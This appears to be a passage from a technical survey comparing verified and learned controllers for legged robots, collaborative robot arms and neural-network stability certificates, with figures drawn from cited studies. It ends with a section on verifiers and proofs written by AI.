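Model-based control also became easier to apply to complex robots. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) used a standard optimisation algorithm and a freely available simulator to make a real four-legged robot walk on two legs and to control a full-sized humanoid, both in real time. Like the MPC in the drone races, this controller is unverified. Since neither side of these comparisons is verified, the performance differences come from design and training. A verified version of MPC would have to give up some further performance to cover unknown friction and model error.

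### Learned policies guided by models

Many recent controllers combine the two methods. *DTC* (Jenelten, He and colleagues, 2023) addresses terrain such as gaps and stepping stones, where few places are safe to step. A policy that learns by trial and error rarely succeeds there, so it gets little reward to learn from. In *DTC*, a model-based planner chooses the footholds and a neural network learns to hit them. The network also worked with planners that were not used in training. This division could help verification, because engineers could check the choice of footholds separately, though they would still have no proof that the robot's feet land on them.

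Models can also help only during training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2023), Miller, Fahmi and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the motions and motor torques of a model-based controller. The policy was less sensitive than model-based controllers to errors in the model and in the estimated state, and it walked over varied outdoor terrain on a real robot. *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026) rewards a humanoid's policy for following an MPC plan. The guided policies withstood pushes better than a purely learned one in every direction tested. Planning one full gait cycle ahead gave the best overall results, and updating the plan more than ten times a second did not improve them further.

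Policies trained by reinforcement learning often settle on a single gait for all speeds. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Kotecha, Nair and Kolathaya, 2025) describes a planner that runs while the robot walks and continuously adjusts its gait, using a learned estimate of the reward. The planner cut energy use on a simulated Go1 by up to 36%.

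These designs improved performance, which suggests that planning with a model does not in itself slow a legged robot down. None of them has a proof that covers the whole robot.

### Proved filters and learned filters

"Safety" means very different things in filters for legged robots. Smit-Anseeuw and colleagues built a filter for the robot Rabbit that uses a computed safe region. In *Agile But Safe* (2024), the safety component is instead a neural network. One policy runs fast among obstacles, and a second takes over when the network predicts that the first will fail. The researchers trained the network on recorded runs of the fast policy. To keep it from memorising details, they gave it only the robot's velocity, the goal's position and measurements of the surrounding obstacles.

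The network predicts failures only for that policy, so it has to be retrained if the policy changes. It has no proven bound on its error rate, though sampling could provide one in simulation, as it did for the cart and the drone. *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability* (2024) similarly uses a network to approximate the states from which a two-link walker can return to a stable gait. This avoids the 36-hour calculation but loses the guarantee that calculation provides.

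*SHIELD* (2025) takes an intermediate approach for humanoids, with a barrier function that has to hold only on average, under a learned model of the robot's motion. In the simplest version of such a condition, h is positive when the robot is safe, and the filter requires that

E[h(next state)] ≥ α · h(current state)

with α slightly below 1. If h never exceeds M and starts at h₀, the probability of a violation within K steps is at most 1 − (h₀/M)αᴷ. With α = 0.999 and the safest possible start, this limit is 39% after 500 steps. Setting α closer to 1 lowers the limit but forces the filter to intervene earlier, so the designer trades speed against assurance with a single number. The limit also assumes that the learned model is right.

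*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains a certificate together with a policy for keeping a Go1 in a handstand on a moving platform. A second network learns a measure of distance between motions, and training penalises the policy when the robot does not approach its target motion at a rate α by this measure. The paper's results table shows no failures in 2,500 simulated episodes, compared with failure rates of 99% for plain reinforcement learning and 20% for a method that adapts to its surroundings, but the text gives average failure rates of 10%, 89% and 38% respectively. On a real robot, the handstand stayed within a circle of 0.8 metres' radius in winds of up to 9.6 m/s, although training had not included such winds.

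The penalty clearly helps, but the guarantee behind it does not hold. Training checks only sampled states, and the theory assumes smooth dynamics, which foot contact violates. The main theorem also has a sign error. It sums upper bounds on the size of every term in the robot's dynamics and concludes that motions converge at rate α if the sum is below α, which would make faster convergence easier to prove than slower convergence.

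The one-variable system ẋ = x − x³, with x between −1 and 1, shows the problem. The total is 4 for the ordinary measure of distance, so α = 5 satisfies the condition. But the system rests at both 0 and 1, so motions that start at these two points never approach each other. The handstand controller therefore belongs at the "testing only" level, and its success is evidence for a better training signal.

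## Robot arms and manipulation

A robot arm that works near people has to do its job without hurting them. Engineers can state the safety requirement mathematically, because it depends on distances, speeds and impact energies, and real arms already run with proofs that they meet it. Proving that an arm does its job also requires a mathematical specification, which is often harder to write. An engineer can specify "put the cup on the shelf" as a region where the cup should end up, but nobody has a usable formula for "fold the shirt".

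### The ordinary industrial rules

The usual reference point for safety is ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compare its 2011 and 2025 editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The 2025 edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It describes several ways of sharing, and two of them matter most here:

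- Speed and separation monitoring slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it before they can touch. The formula for the required distance is now binding.
- Power and force limiting permits contact if it is gentle enough. The standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. The list is advisory, but whoever installs the robot has to measure the contact forces.

The standard also defines a reduced speed of at most 0.25 m/s. It excludes consumer products and service robots that deal with the public, so it does not cover a household robot that folds laundry.

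The distance formula is the stopping rule from earlier, except that the obstacle walks towards the robot. Suppose a person at distance d approaches at speed w, and the arm moves towards them at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes at a. Together they must not use up more than the distance minus a safety margin C:

w(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d − C

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 metres. With these values, the arm may move at 1.41 m/s when the person is two metres away and at 0.56 m/s at one metre. It must stop when the person is closer than 0.49 metres. The formula assumes that the person keeps walking straight at the arm, but people working beside a robot arm rarely do this.

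### A shield that always keeps a way to stop

Thumm and Althoff (2022) built a safety filter for a learned policy in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*. The policy moves a simulated six-joint arm over a table where a person is working, and chooses a new target position for the joints five times a second. The filter, which they call a shield, repeats the following check 250 times a second:

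1. It takes the measured position of the person's body and computes everywhere each body part could be until the arm has stopped, assuming that none moves faster than 2 m/s.
2. It plans the next 4 milliseconds of the motion that the policy asked for, followed by braking to a full stop along the same path.
3. It encloses each moving link of the arm and each body part in a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends) and tests whether any arm capsule could touch a human one before the arm is at rest.
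4. If none could, the arm makes the 4-millisecond move. Otherwise it carries out the braking manoeuvre that the previous check approved.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and every approved move comes with an approved stop. By induction, the arm always has a safe manoeuvre available as long as the person stays within the speed limit. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so the network can be any size. It doesn't rule out all contact, since a person can still walk into a stopped arm.

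Thumm and Althoff trained policies with and without the shield. With random goals, both policies reached about 65% of them. The unshielded policy hit the person in roughly 20% of episodes, and the shielded one never did. About 10% of the shielded episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

In a second test, the person always stood on the shortest path to the goal. The shielded policy learned to go around the person. The unshielded policy never learned to reach the goal and was still colliding in about a quarter of episodes late in training. Each collision ended the episode, so the unshielded policy was probably trained on too little data from beyond the person to learn the detour.

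These results show that the shield need not reduce task success, but they are weak evidence about speed, because an episode could last up to 20 seconds and a slower arm could still have counted as successful. The person's movements came from a single recording with varied starting points. The unshielded policy may also have been a weak baseline, although Thumm and Althoff tried to improve it with faster control and a penalty for collisions.

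A follow-up, *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), studied how often the arm has to brake. On a reaching task near a simulated person, the shield intervened in 2.5% of the policy's steps. When the shield tried replacing the action before braking, this fell to about 0.25% with no loss of reward. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) built a shield into *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of simulated collaboration tasks. With the shield running, policies trained partly to imitate an expert could outperform that expert.

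### Allowing harmless contact

Requiring a robot arm to stop before anyone can touch it is stricter than necessary, because a slow, blunt arm does no harm. The SARA shield in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the arm keep moving if its kinetic energy at any possible contact stays below a limit for the body part it would touch.

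The energy limits depend heavily on whether the arm could trap the person against something. For a hand hit by a sharp edge, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if it is clamped against a table. The shield therefore also checks whether clamping is possible. It rules out clamping if, for example, the gap is wider than the body part or the arm is moving away from the table.

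To measure the effect on productivity, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing close-up tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stationary arm. They then simulated a pick-and-place arm moving among the recorded people under different safety rules. The table's second column shows how much of its motion the arm completed compared with an arm that ignored people, and the third gives roughly how long the same work would take.

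| Rule | Motion completed | Time for the same work | Proved safe under their assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base (ISO) | 6.8% | 14.7× | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s (ISO) | 38.5% | 2.6× | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment (the 2022 shield's rule) | 59.2% | 1.7× | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | 1.6× | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | 1.2× | Yes |
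| SARA shield | 92.6% | 1.1× | Yes |

The first and third rules have nearly the same specification, that the arm must stop before a person reaches it. The increase from 6.8% to 59.2% therefore comes from tracking the person and calculating more precisely, which reduces the uncertainty and proof-class losses. The next increase, to 82.3%, comes mostly from relaxing the specification to allow gentle contact. Proving which contacts cannot trap anyone adds the last ten percentage points.

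On a real arm, the SARA shield completed 93.7% of the motion of an unshielded arm that ignored people, compared with 55.9% for the last-moment rule. In this setting, the fastest verified method far outperformed the unverified rules. The tasks kept people close to the arm nearly all the time, which especially hurt the fixed zone's results. The differences would be smaller in a factory where people only occasionally walk past.

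The flat limit of 0.25 m/s is too slow for some contacts and too fast for others because it doesn't depend on what the arm might hit. In Thumm and colleagues' collision tests, the arm had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg, which gives it 0.13 joules of kinetic energy at that speed. This is well below the 0.49 joules they allow for a blunt blow to the hand, slightly above the 0.11 they allow for the face, and more than six times the limit for a hand clamped under a sharp edge.

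The shield's guarantee assumes that the tracking system has a known maximum error and that people don't move faster than 1.6 m/s or throw themselves against the arm. Under these conditions, none of the clamping forces that Thumm and colleagues measured exceeded its limit.

A robot's allowed speed also depends on which body parts the limits protect. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) applied the SARA limits to a partly learned system in a factory. The system's peak energy was 0.295 joules, which is acceptable for hands. The researchers left out the head because the robot stays below 1.2 metres. Energy grows with the square of speed, so protecting the head as well would require lowering the robot's slow-down speed from 70% of normal to about 43%, which is a specification loss.

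### Predicting people more precisely

Parma and colleagues wanted to avoid the assumption that a person always keeps walking at the arm. Their barrier function uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and arm during an emergency stop. They compared three controllers on a simulated industrial arm over 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work:

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
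|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ISO speed formula | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9% |
| Barrier function, can slow down and must stay near the path | 789 | 92.9% |

The third controller completed 19 times as many laps as the ordinary controller, but this probably overstates the benefit. The ordinary controller ran at 15% of normal speed on average and the third at 81%, which would explain only a fivefold difference. The ordinary controller also wasn't allowed to leave its path, so it had to wait whenever someone stood in the way.

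In Parma and colleagues' hardware test, the predicted distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the arm couldn't reverse quickly enough. This contradicts their conclusion that the framework mathematically guarantees safety. Thumm and Althoff's shield avoids this problem by approving a move only if a complete stop is already available. Some of the extra laps may therefore have come from a weaker guarantee.

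The shields described so far assume reliable tracking, typically from a motion-capture system, which few factories have. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replaced motion capture with cameras and a neural network that predicts how a person will move. They used conformal prediction, which measures the network's errors on held-out recordings and enlarges its predicted regions until they contain the person's actual movement at a chosen rate, here 99.99%. The resulting regions had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those from the standard assumption that a person can move at 2 m/s in any direction. Smaller regions should let the arm keep moving more often, although the study measured volume, not speed.

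In exchange, statistical verification replaces the proof. With 99.999% confidence, the system has at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours in the simulated test, or about one in 120 years of continuous work. Collaborative robots usually have to meet a limit of one per million hours. The older 2 m/s assumption gave a bound about six times lower in the same test. The new bound relies on recordings of a single test person and assumes that someone is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. Thumm and colleagues say that certification would need more than this bound, including redundant hardware.

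### Proving a planned path clear

Many arms work behind a fence, where the main danger is hitting a shelf, the product or another arm. A common planner, the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), connects random joint positions until it links the start to the goal. Ordinary planners test each connection for collisions only at separate points. If an outstretched one-metre arm turns by 0.05 radians between tests, its tip moves five centimetres, and the planner can miss a thin obstacle in between.

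Amice and Dai (2022), working with Russ Tedrake, closed such gaps in *Finding and Optimizing Certified, Collision-Free Regions in Configuration Space for Robot Manipulators*. A plane fits between two convex solids if and only if they don't overlap. The method looks for a plane that moves with the joints and stays between the two solids for every joint position in a region. A change of variables turns sines and cosines into ratios of polynomials, so the method only has to show that certain polynomials never go negative, which the sum-of-squares search described earlier can do.

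Proving that a whole region is free of collisions is slow, but a single motion plan needs a proof only for the path it follows. *Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second* (2023) proves that each pair of solids stays apart along the whole path, in at most a few hundred milliseconds per pair. Certifying a complete RRT plan for two arms with 12 joints takes about a second. Unlike the shields, this certificate does not cover people or other moving objects, and it holds only if the arms follow the plan and the map of the surroundings is right.

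*FLASH-CBF-RRT* (2026) found that steering a standard RRT planner with barrier functions added little planning time. Both versions solved the same 689 problems, in 17.24 milliseconds with barrier functions and 17.00 without. The barrier version's paths needed 28% less joint movement, but that advantage would probably shrink against smoothed paths, since raw RRT paths wander and engineers normally smooth them before use. One of the standard planner's paths contained a collision. The paper's own improved planner ran more than twice as fast as a competing planner on a 17-joint robot.

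A certificate has little effect on cycle time if planning is a small part of the cycle. *cuRoboV2-Fast* (2026), an uncertified planner, reports that planning takes 1% of the cycle in one deployment, which would be a tenth of a second in a ten-second cycle. A certificate that doubled the planning time would lengthen that cycle by 1%, while one that took a second would lengthen it by 10%, unless the computer computed the certificate during the previous motion.

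### Tasks without a specification

For jobs like clearing a cluttered table, researchers increasingly use vision-language-action policies, which are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. No published verified controller seems to attempt the same range of tasks, so there is no performance gap to measure. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, points to the reason, which is that formal methods need an explicit physical model and a certificate that a computer can handle. Placing a bowl on a cabinet has a specification, because a simulator can check whether the bowl is there, but it lacks a model that predicts how the camera image will change as the arm moves. Folding cloth lacks both a specification and such a model.

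Engineers can still add a safety layer to such a policy. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added one to π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. A separate vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, and depth cameras locate it. The layer then encloses the object and the gripper in separate ellipsoids and uses a barrier function to keep them apart while changing the policy's movement as little as possible.

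Hu and colleagues tested the layer in SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 1,600 episodes with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. Collisions did not end an episode. The four task groups test different skills, and the "Long" group contains tasks with several stages.

| Task group | Success, no layer | Success, with layer | No collision, no layer | No collision, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
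| Spatial | 59.3% | 68.5% | 14.0% | 68.0% |
| Goal | 60.0% | 82.8% | 20.0% | 76.5% |
| Object | 57.5% | 72.5% | 18.0% | 71.3% |
| Long | 54.3% | 46.3% | 16.5% | 59.8% |
| Average | 57.8% | 67.5% | 17.1% | 68.9% |

The layer raised average success by almost ten points, because an arm that knocks things over often hides or moves the object it is supposed to pick up. The share of episodes that were both successful and free of collisions rose more, from at most 17.1% without the layer to at least 36.4% with it. The second figure is the minimum overlap between the two rates in the last row.

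The arm still hit something in 31% of episodes, despite a theorem that the gripper will not touch the obstacle. The theorem holds only if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Hu and colleagues trace most of the remaining collisions to errors in these steps, and others to parts of the arm that the layer doesn't cover. The proof is sound, but it applies only to the last stage of the process. The earlier stages are unverified, so the whole system belongs at the "testing only" level.

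Success fell on the Long tasks. Hu and colleagues explain that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm to positions that were rare in the policy's training, such as unusually high above the table, and the policy then fails to recover. This is more likely to happen during a long task.

Newer layers are designed to prevent it. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier conditions while the policy is generating its movements, so the plan accounts for the obstacle in advance instead of being corrected one action at a time. On SafeLIBERO this gave 81.6% success and 82.8% of episodes without a collision, better than both the plain policy and a layer that corrects single actions. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers the arm back towards the goal after each detour, and reports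 higher success and fewer collisions than Hu and colleagues' layer. Steering back requires information about where the task is heading, which is much more than the layer needs to avoid an obstacle.

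## How far synthesis and verification tools have advanced

Better tools can reduce only the proof-class and search losses, and they have greatly reduced both on small machines since 2019. Researchers can now train a neural controller for a simulated drone with six state variables in an hour and a half, then prove in under a minute that it is stable. Few of the studies behind this progress measure whether the controllers also do their tasks better.

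### Training a controller and its certificate together

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020; first presented in 2019) splits the work between two programs, a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts a controller and a neural Lyapunov function V until V decreases along the motion from every sample state. The falsifier then searches the whole region for a state where V does not decrease. Any counterexample is added to the samples, and the loop repeats until the falsifier proves that none remains.

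Chang and colleagues' certified regions were in some cases 600% larger than the region guaranteed for a standard linear controller, according to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025). Their controllers were still linear, and only the Lyapunov function V was a neural network. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used neural networks for both. One of its checkers was a mixed-integer solver, which handles more state variables than the 2019 falsifier but requires engineers to replace the machine's equations with straight-line pieces.

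Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) argued in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that the earlier methods were also stricter than necessary. Those methods required the Lyapunov function V to fall everywhere in a box of states, but certified only the largest level set of V that fit inside the box. Their own method requires V to fall only at states in the box where V is below a threshold ρ, and requires the next state from each of these to stay in the box. It certifies all of these states.

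In one example, a point on a plane moves a tenth of the way to the centre at every step. It converges from every start in a square around the centre, and the new condition certifies the whole square. With the squared distance from the centre as the Lyapunov function V, the older methods certify only the largest circle that fits inside the square, which covers 79% of its area.

The checker in this work is alpha-beta-CROWN, which, as described earlier, encloses nonlinear formulas between straight lines and splits any box that fails. A single network unit shows why splitting helps. A standard unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input lies between −1 and 3, the best straight line above this function has a value of 0.75 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. Splitting the range at 0 removes this error because the function is straight on each piece.

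Training on counterexamples removes actual failures, but it does nothing to make these straight-line bounds tight, so a stable controller can still take hours to verify. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore trained on the bounds themselves. For the six-variable drone, the procedure goes as follows:

1. The program divides the state space into about 46,000 boxes.
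2. For each box, it computes an upper bound on how badly the Lyapunov condition could fail. The bound comes from ordinary matrix arithmetic, so the training algorithm can work out how each network parameter affects it and push it down.
3. After each pass, the program splits every box that still fails, along the axis that helps most.
4. At the end, it hands its 29 million boxes to the verifier. About 96% of them already pass, and the verifier splits the rest further.

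The choice of training samples matters as much as how the program uses them. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a function that is below 1 at all the states from which the machine recovers, and only at those, and rises to 1 at the edge of that region. An estimate of this function lets the program draw samples from both sides of the edge. On the cart-pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all random samples would have fallen outside it. Across the test systems, the certified regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of earlier ones. Verification was 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, the solver that Chang and colleagues had used.

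These tools have also become easier to use. The 2026 tutorial on alpha-beta-CROWN by Li and colleagues explains how to write stability, barrier and contraction requirements as conditions to check over a box of inputs. An engineer can switch from one kind of check to another by changing a few lines of code, and existing dReal scripts run on alpha-beta-CROWN after a one-line change.

### Certified regions since 2019

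The table lists the largest or most demanding systems in each study. In the rows with an "estimated state", the controller receives only some measurements, and a second network, the observer, estimates the rest. The proof must also cover the observer's errors. Yang and colleagues were the first to prove stability for neural controllers of this kind. The plain numbers are volumes in mixed units, so they can be compared only between rows for the same system.

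| Year | Study | System (state variables) | Controller | Certified region | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chang and colleagues | Simple nonlinear systems | Linear | Up to 600% larger than a standard linear design's | – |
| 2024 | Yang and colleagues | Planar drone (6) | Neural | 3.29 | 1.1 hours |
| 2024 | Yang and colleagues | Planar drone, estimated state (8) | Neural, with observer | 0.0000000067 | 8.9 hours |
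| 2024 | Shi and colleagues | Planar drone (6) | Neural | 54.39 | 49 seconds |
| 2024 | Shi and colleagues | Planar drone, estimated state (8) | Neural, with observer | 0.0000011 | 0.8 hours |
| 2026 | Harapanahalli and colleagues | Drone in three dimensions (10) | Neural | A box, for contraction only | Within 11 minutes of training |

Shi and colleagues also compared three generations of tools on the same benchmarks: Wu and colleagues' 2023 method, Yang and colleagues' 2024 method, and their own. The shares below are each certified volume divided by the volume of the box that Shi and colleagues set for the system.

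| System | State variables | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 9.3% | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Path-following vehicle, strong steering | 2 | 39.9% | 50.8% | 57.8% |
| Pendulum, estimated state | 4 | – | 26.8% | 52.3% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.2% | – | 8.4% |
| Planar drone | 6 | – | 0.06% | 1.0% |
| Planar drone, estimated state | 8 | – | 0.0007% | 0.1% |

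The two-variable problems have little room left for improvement. The pendulum's box covers almost two full turns in each direction, and the newest method certifies nearly all of it. The drone's 1% is also better than it looks, because its Lyapunov function is quadratic and the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a six-dimensional box fills only 8% of it. The drone's certified volume grew about 16-fold, which corresponds to 1.6 times the length along each axis. The 164-fold increase with an estimated state corresponds to 1.9 times the length.

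The speed-up is large but somewhat overstated, because verification time leaves out training. Shi and colleagues' training often took longer than that of Yang and colleagues. On the hardest system, however, training and verification together took 2.8 hours, while the older method's verification alone took 8.9. The verifier had to start from the boxes that training had already split, and without them it ran out of time after 12 hours. For the planar drone, the 2026 tutorial reports a fivefold speed-up from this kind of training, far less than the 80-fold in the original paper. The tutorial may compare different models or leave out the reuse of boxes.

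Wu and colleagues published a controller for a planar aircraft with six variables, but Yang and colleagues found a fault in the implementation, and training no longer worked after they corrected it.

### Why the number of state variables still matters

The verifier processed 12 boxes for the strong-motor pendulum, about 18,000 for the cart-pole, 154 million for the planar drone and 2.7 billion for the drone with an estimated state. The last of these runs processed almost a million boxes a second. If the 2.7 billion boxes were spread evenly, each of the eight axes would be divided into about 15 pieces. At the same density, a full drone with twelve state variables would need about 10¹⁴ boxes, which would take four years at the same speed, or a day and a half on a thousand such machines. Better splitting would reduce the number of boxes, but verifying a legged robot with 36 variables would probably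 still be infeasible.

Network size is a smaller obstacle than the range of states a proof must cover. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe benchmarks that include image classifiers with up to 138 million parameters and 150,000 inputs. The networks in the benchmark on the stability of neural controllers have only 275 parameters and six inputs. Image benchmarks usually test whether small changes to one picture can change its label, so the verifier checks only a tiny box of inputs. A stability proof has to cover every state from which the machine might start. Even the competition's stability benchmark required less than a complete proof in 2024, when its questions covered random pieces of the planar drone's region (*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*,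 2024).

Harapanahalli and colleagues' drone has more state variables than any other system in the table, yet its proof needed only 100 boxes. The proof covers positions within 10 metres of the centre, speeds of up to 5 m/s along each axis and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. The contraction condition concerns a matrix with 100 entries, each known only to within an interval. Checking every combination of extreme values would take 2¹⁰⁰ calculations. A 1994 theorem by Jiri Rohn reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can do in parallel. Training took under 11 minutes on a desktop computer.

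The proof takes little computation partly because it establishes less. It does not show that the drone stays inside the box or limit the commands. Its model also assumes that the drone turns at exactly the rate the controller commands, so it ignores motor lag. The number of matrix calculations per box doubles with each added state variable and would reach 69 billion for the legged robot.

Scaling to higher-dimensional systems remains a limitation of tools from the second half of 2026. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) certifies controllers for six systems under bounded disturbances, but reports that verification can become intractable as state variables are added. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* uses networks that make the Lyapunov function V positive by design, which leaves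 fewer conditions to check. It lists higher-dimensional systems as future work.

### Larger regions are not the same as better performance

Shi and colleagues compared certified controllers only with one another, mainly on region size and verification time. Neither measures how quickly the drone reaches its hover point or how much it wobbles on the way.

The structured method just mentioned enlarges the certified region after training ends, without changing the controller. The vehicle in its path-following test therefore drives exactly as before, but the proof covers more of what it could already do. Certified regions are often smaller than the regions where the controllers actually work, as with the levitated iron ball in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*.

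Regions of equal size can also have very different guarantees about speed. Yang and colleagues' condition contains a number κ, the fraction by which V must fall at every step. If κ is 0.1, V is guaranteed to drop to 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. If κ is 0.001, the same drop is guaranteed only within about 4,600 steps. The actual controller may be faster in either case, but a table of region sizes doesn't show the difference in guarantees. Papers could easily report the guaranteed settling time alongside the region, since it follows from κ and the size of V.

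A larger certified region should let engineers fly a drone harder before a backup controller has to take over, because a drone that a gust throws outside the region loses its guarantee. However, nobody in these studies compared a certified controller with an uncertified learned policy in flight to see whether the performance gap had narrowed. Shi and colleagues also assume that the machine's equations are known exactly. The 2026 work on disturbances begins to relax this assumption, but covering disturbances would normally make the certified region smaller.

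### Controllers that use a camera

Controllers that use a camera are harder to verify, because no equation gives the image that the camera will produce. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced the camera with a learned model of it. Their test case is a car that must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. It has only two state variables, distance (up to 60 metres) and speed (up to 30 m/s). One network estimates the distance from a 32×32-pixel image, and another turns this estimate and the car's speed into a braking command twenty times a second.

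The substitute camera, or world model, is a network with about 30,000 parameters. It draws an image from the car's state and a few extra numbers, each representing a physical condition such as lighting. The verifier can then treat the image as the output of one more formula to bound.

Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and tried to determine whether the car could crash from each one. Their program first searches for crashes in simulation, then computes which states the car could reach. For hard cases, it also works backwards from a crash to find which states could lead to it. The table compares their results with those of Cai and colleagues (2025), whose earlier method used an older type of image generator.

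| Substitute camera | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generator, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Older generator, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Almost all the undecided cells in the last row are ones that the program had not yet analysed.

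No controller could have prevented most of the crashes. With full braking, the benchmark's car slows at 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. If a crash means reaching the obstacle, about 32% of the cells contain starts from which no controller could stop in time. The greyscale controller failed in 34.6% of cells, and the program proved it safe in all the others. On this task, the proof therefore covers nearly every start from which a crash is avoidable. The proof took 1,043 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, or 43 days on a single one, for a system with two state variables.

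Akinwande and colleagues also measured how verification time depends on the network that reads the images. Given about 10 GPU-hours on the colour benchmark, the program proved 120 cells safe with a simple convolutional network of 98,000 parameters. It proved 10 with the benchmark's original network, which has 1.73 million parameters and uses attention (a mechanism also used in language models). The original network's average distance error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the simple one. The colour results in the table use the simple network, so the developers accepted lower accuracy there to make the proof feasible. The extra 0.2 metres of error matters little for this car, which covers that distance in about 7 milliseconds at top speed, but it could matter a lot for a robot hand.

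The proof does not establish how well the world model matches a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested the model on images from a driving simulator. On colour images held out from training, it scored 0.82 on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The guarantee covers only images that the world model can generate, so it excludes dirt on the lens or an unfamiliar kind of obstacle unless the developers add them to the model. Sampling real images could bound the mismatch, but the overall guarantee would then be statistical.

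### Verifiers, certificates and proofs written by AI

Ladner and colleagues report that vibecheck, a verifier written by AI, finished second in the 2026 competition, behind alpha-beta-CROWN and ahead of eleven other tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An older, hand-written tool from the same university came eleventh, but it ran without a graphics processor and entered only 12 of the 30 benchmarks.

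A high rank in the competition doesn't prove that a verifier is correct. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but a tool has to supply evidence only when it reports a violation, in the form of a counterexample. It doesn't have to supply a proof when it reports "verified", so a false "verified" is detected only if a rival tool finds a counterexample. Most of these tools also calculate with finite precision, so rounding errors add to the uncertainty. These weaknesses also affect verifiers that people write, but they matter more when nobody has read most of the code. Using a proof assistant such as Lean would avoid them.

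The natural way to find certificates is to have a model propose them and a checker verify them. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 study that used transformers, the type of network behind language models, to propose Lyapunov functions for given systems. *LLM2Cert*, described earlier, also works this way. A wrong proposal wastes only the time it takes to reject it, so even a low success rate can be useful.

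Existing success rates for AI-written controllers mostly don't measure whether the controllers can be verified. The grader in *Embodied First Exam*, for example, checked only whether each task was done. For verified control, the useful figure would be the share of machines for which a model, given a machine's equations and limits, returns a controller and a certificate that the checker accepts. Researchers would also need to report how well the accepted controllers perform, because a very cautious controller is often the easiest to certify.

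In 2026 AI systems also solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and Lean has checked many of the proofs. This ability should help most with design-time proofs that cover a whole class of controllers, such as Pries and Ryll's stability argument for their drone. If AI can find more arguments of this kind, engineers could avoid much of the computation involved in splitting state spaces into billions of boxes.

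Verifying a particular trained network means proving its Lyapunov condition, an inequality that contains hundreds or thousands of arbitrary numbers and usually has no short proof. An AI system might do better to choose controllers whose structure allows a short proof, but that restriction could reduce performance.

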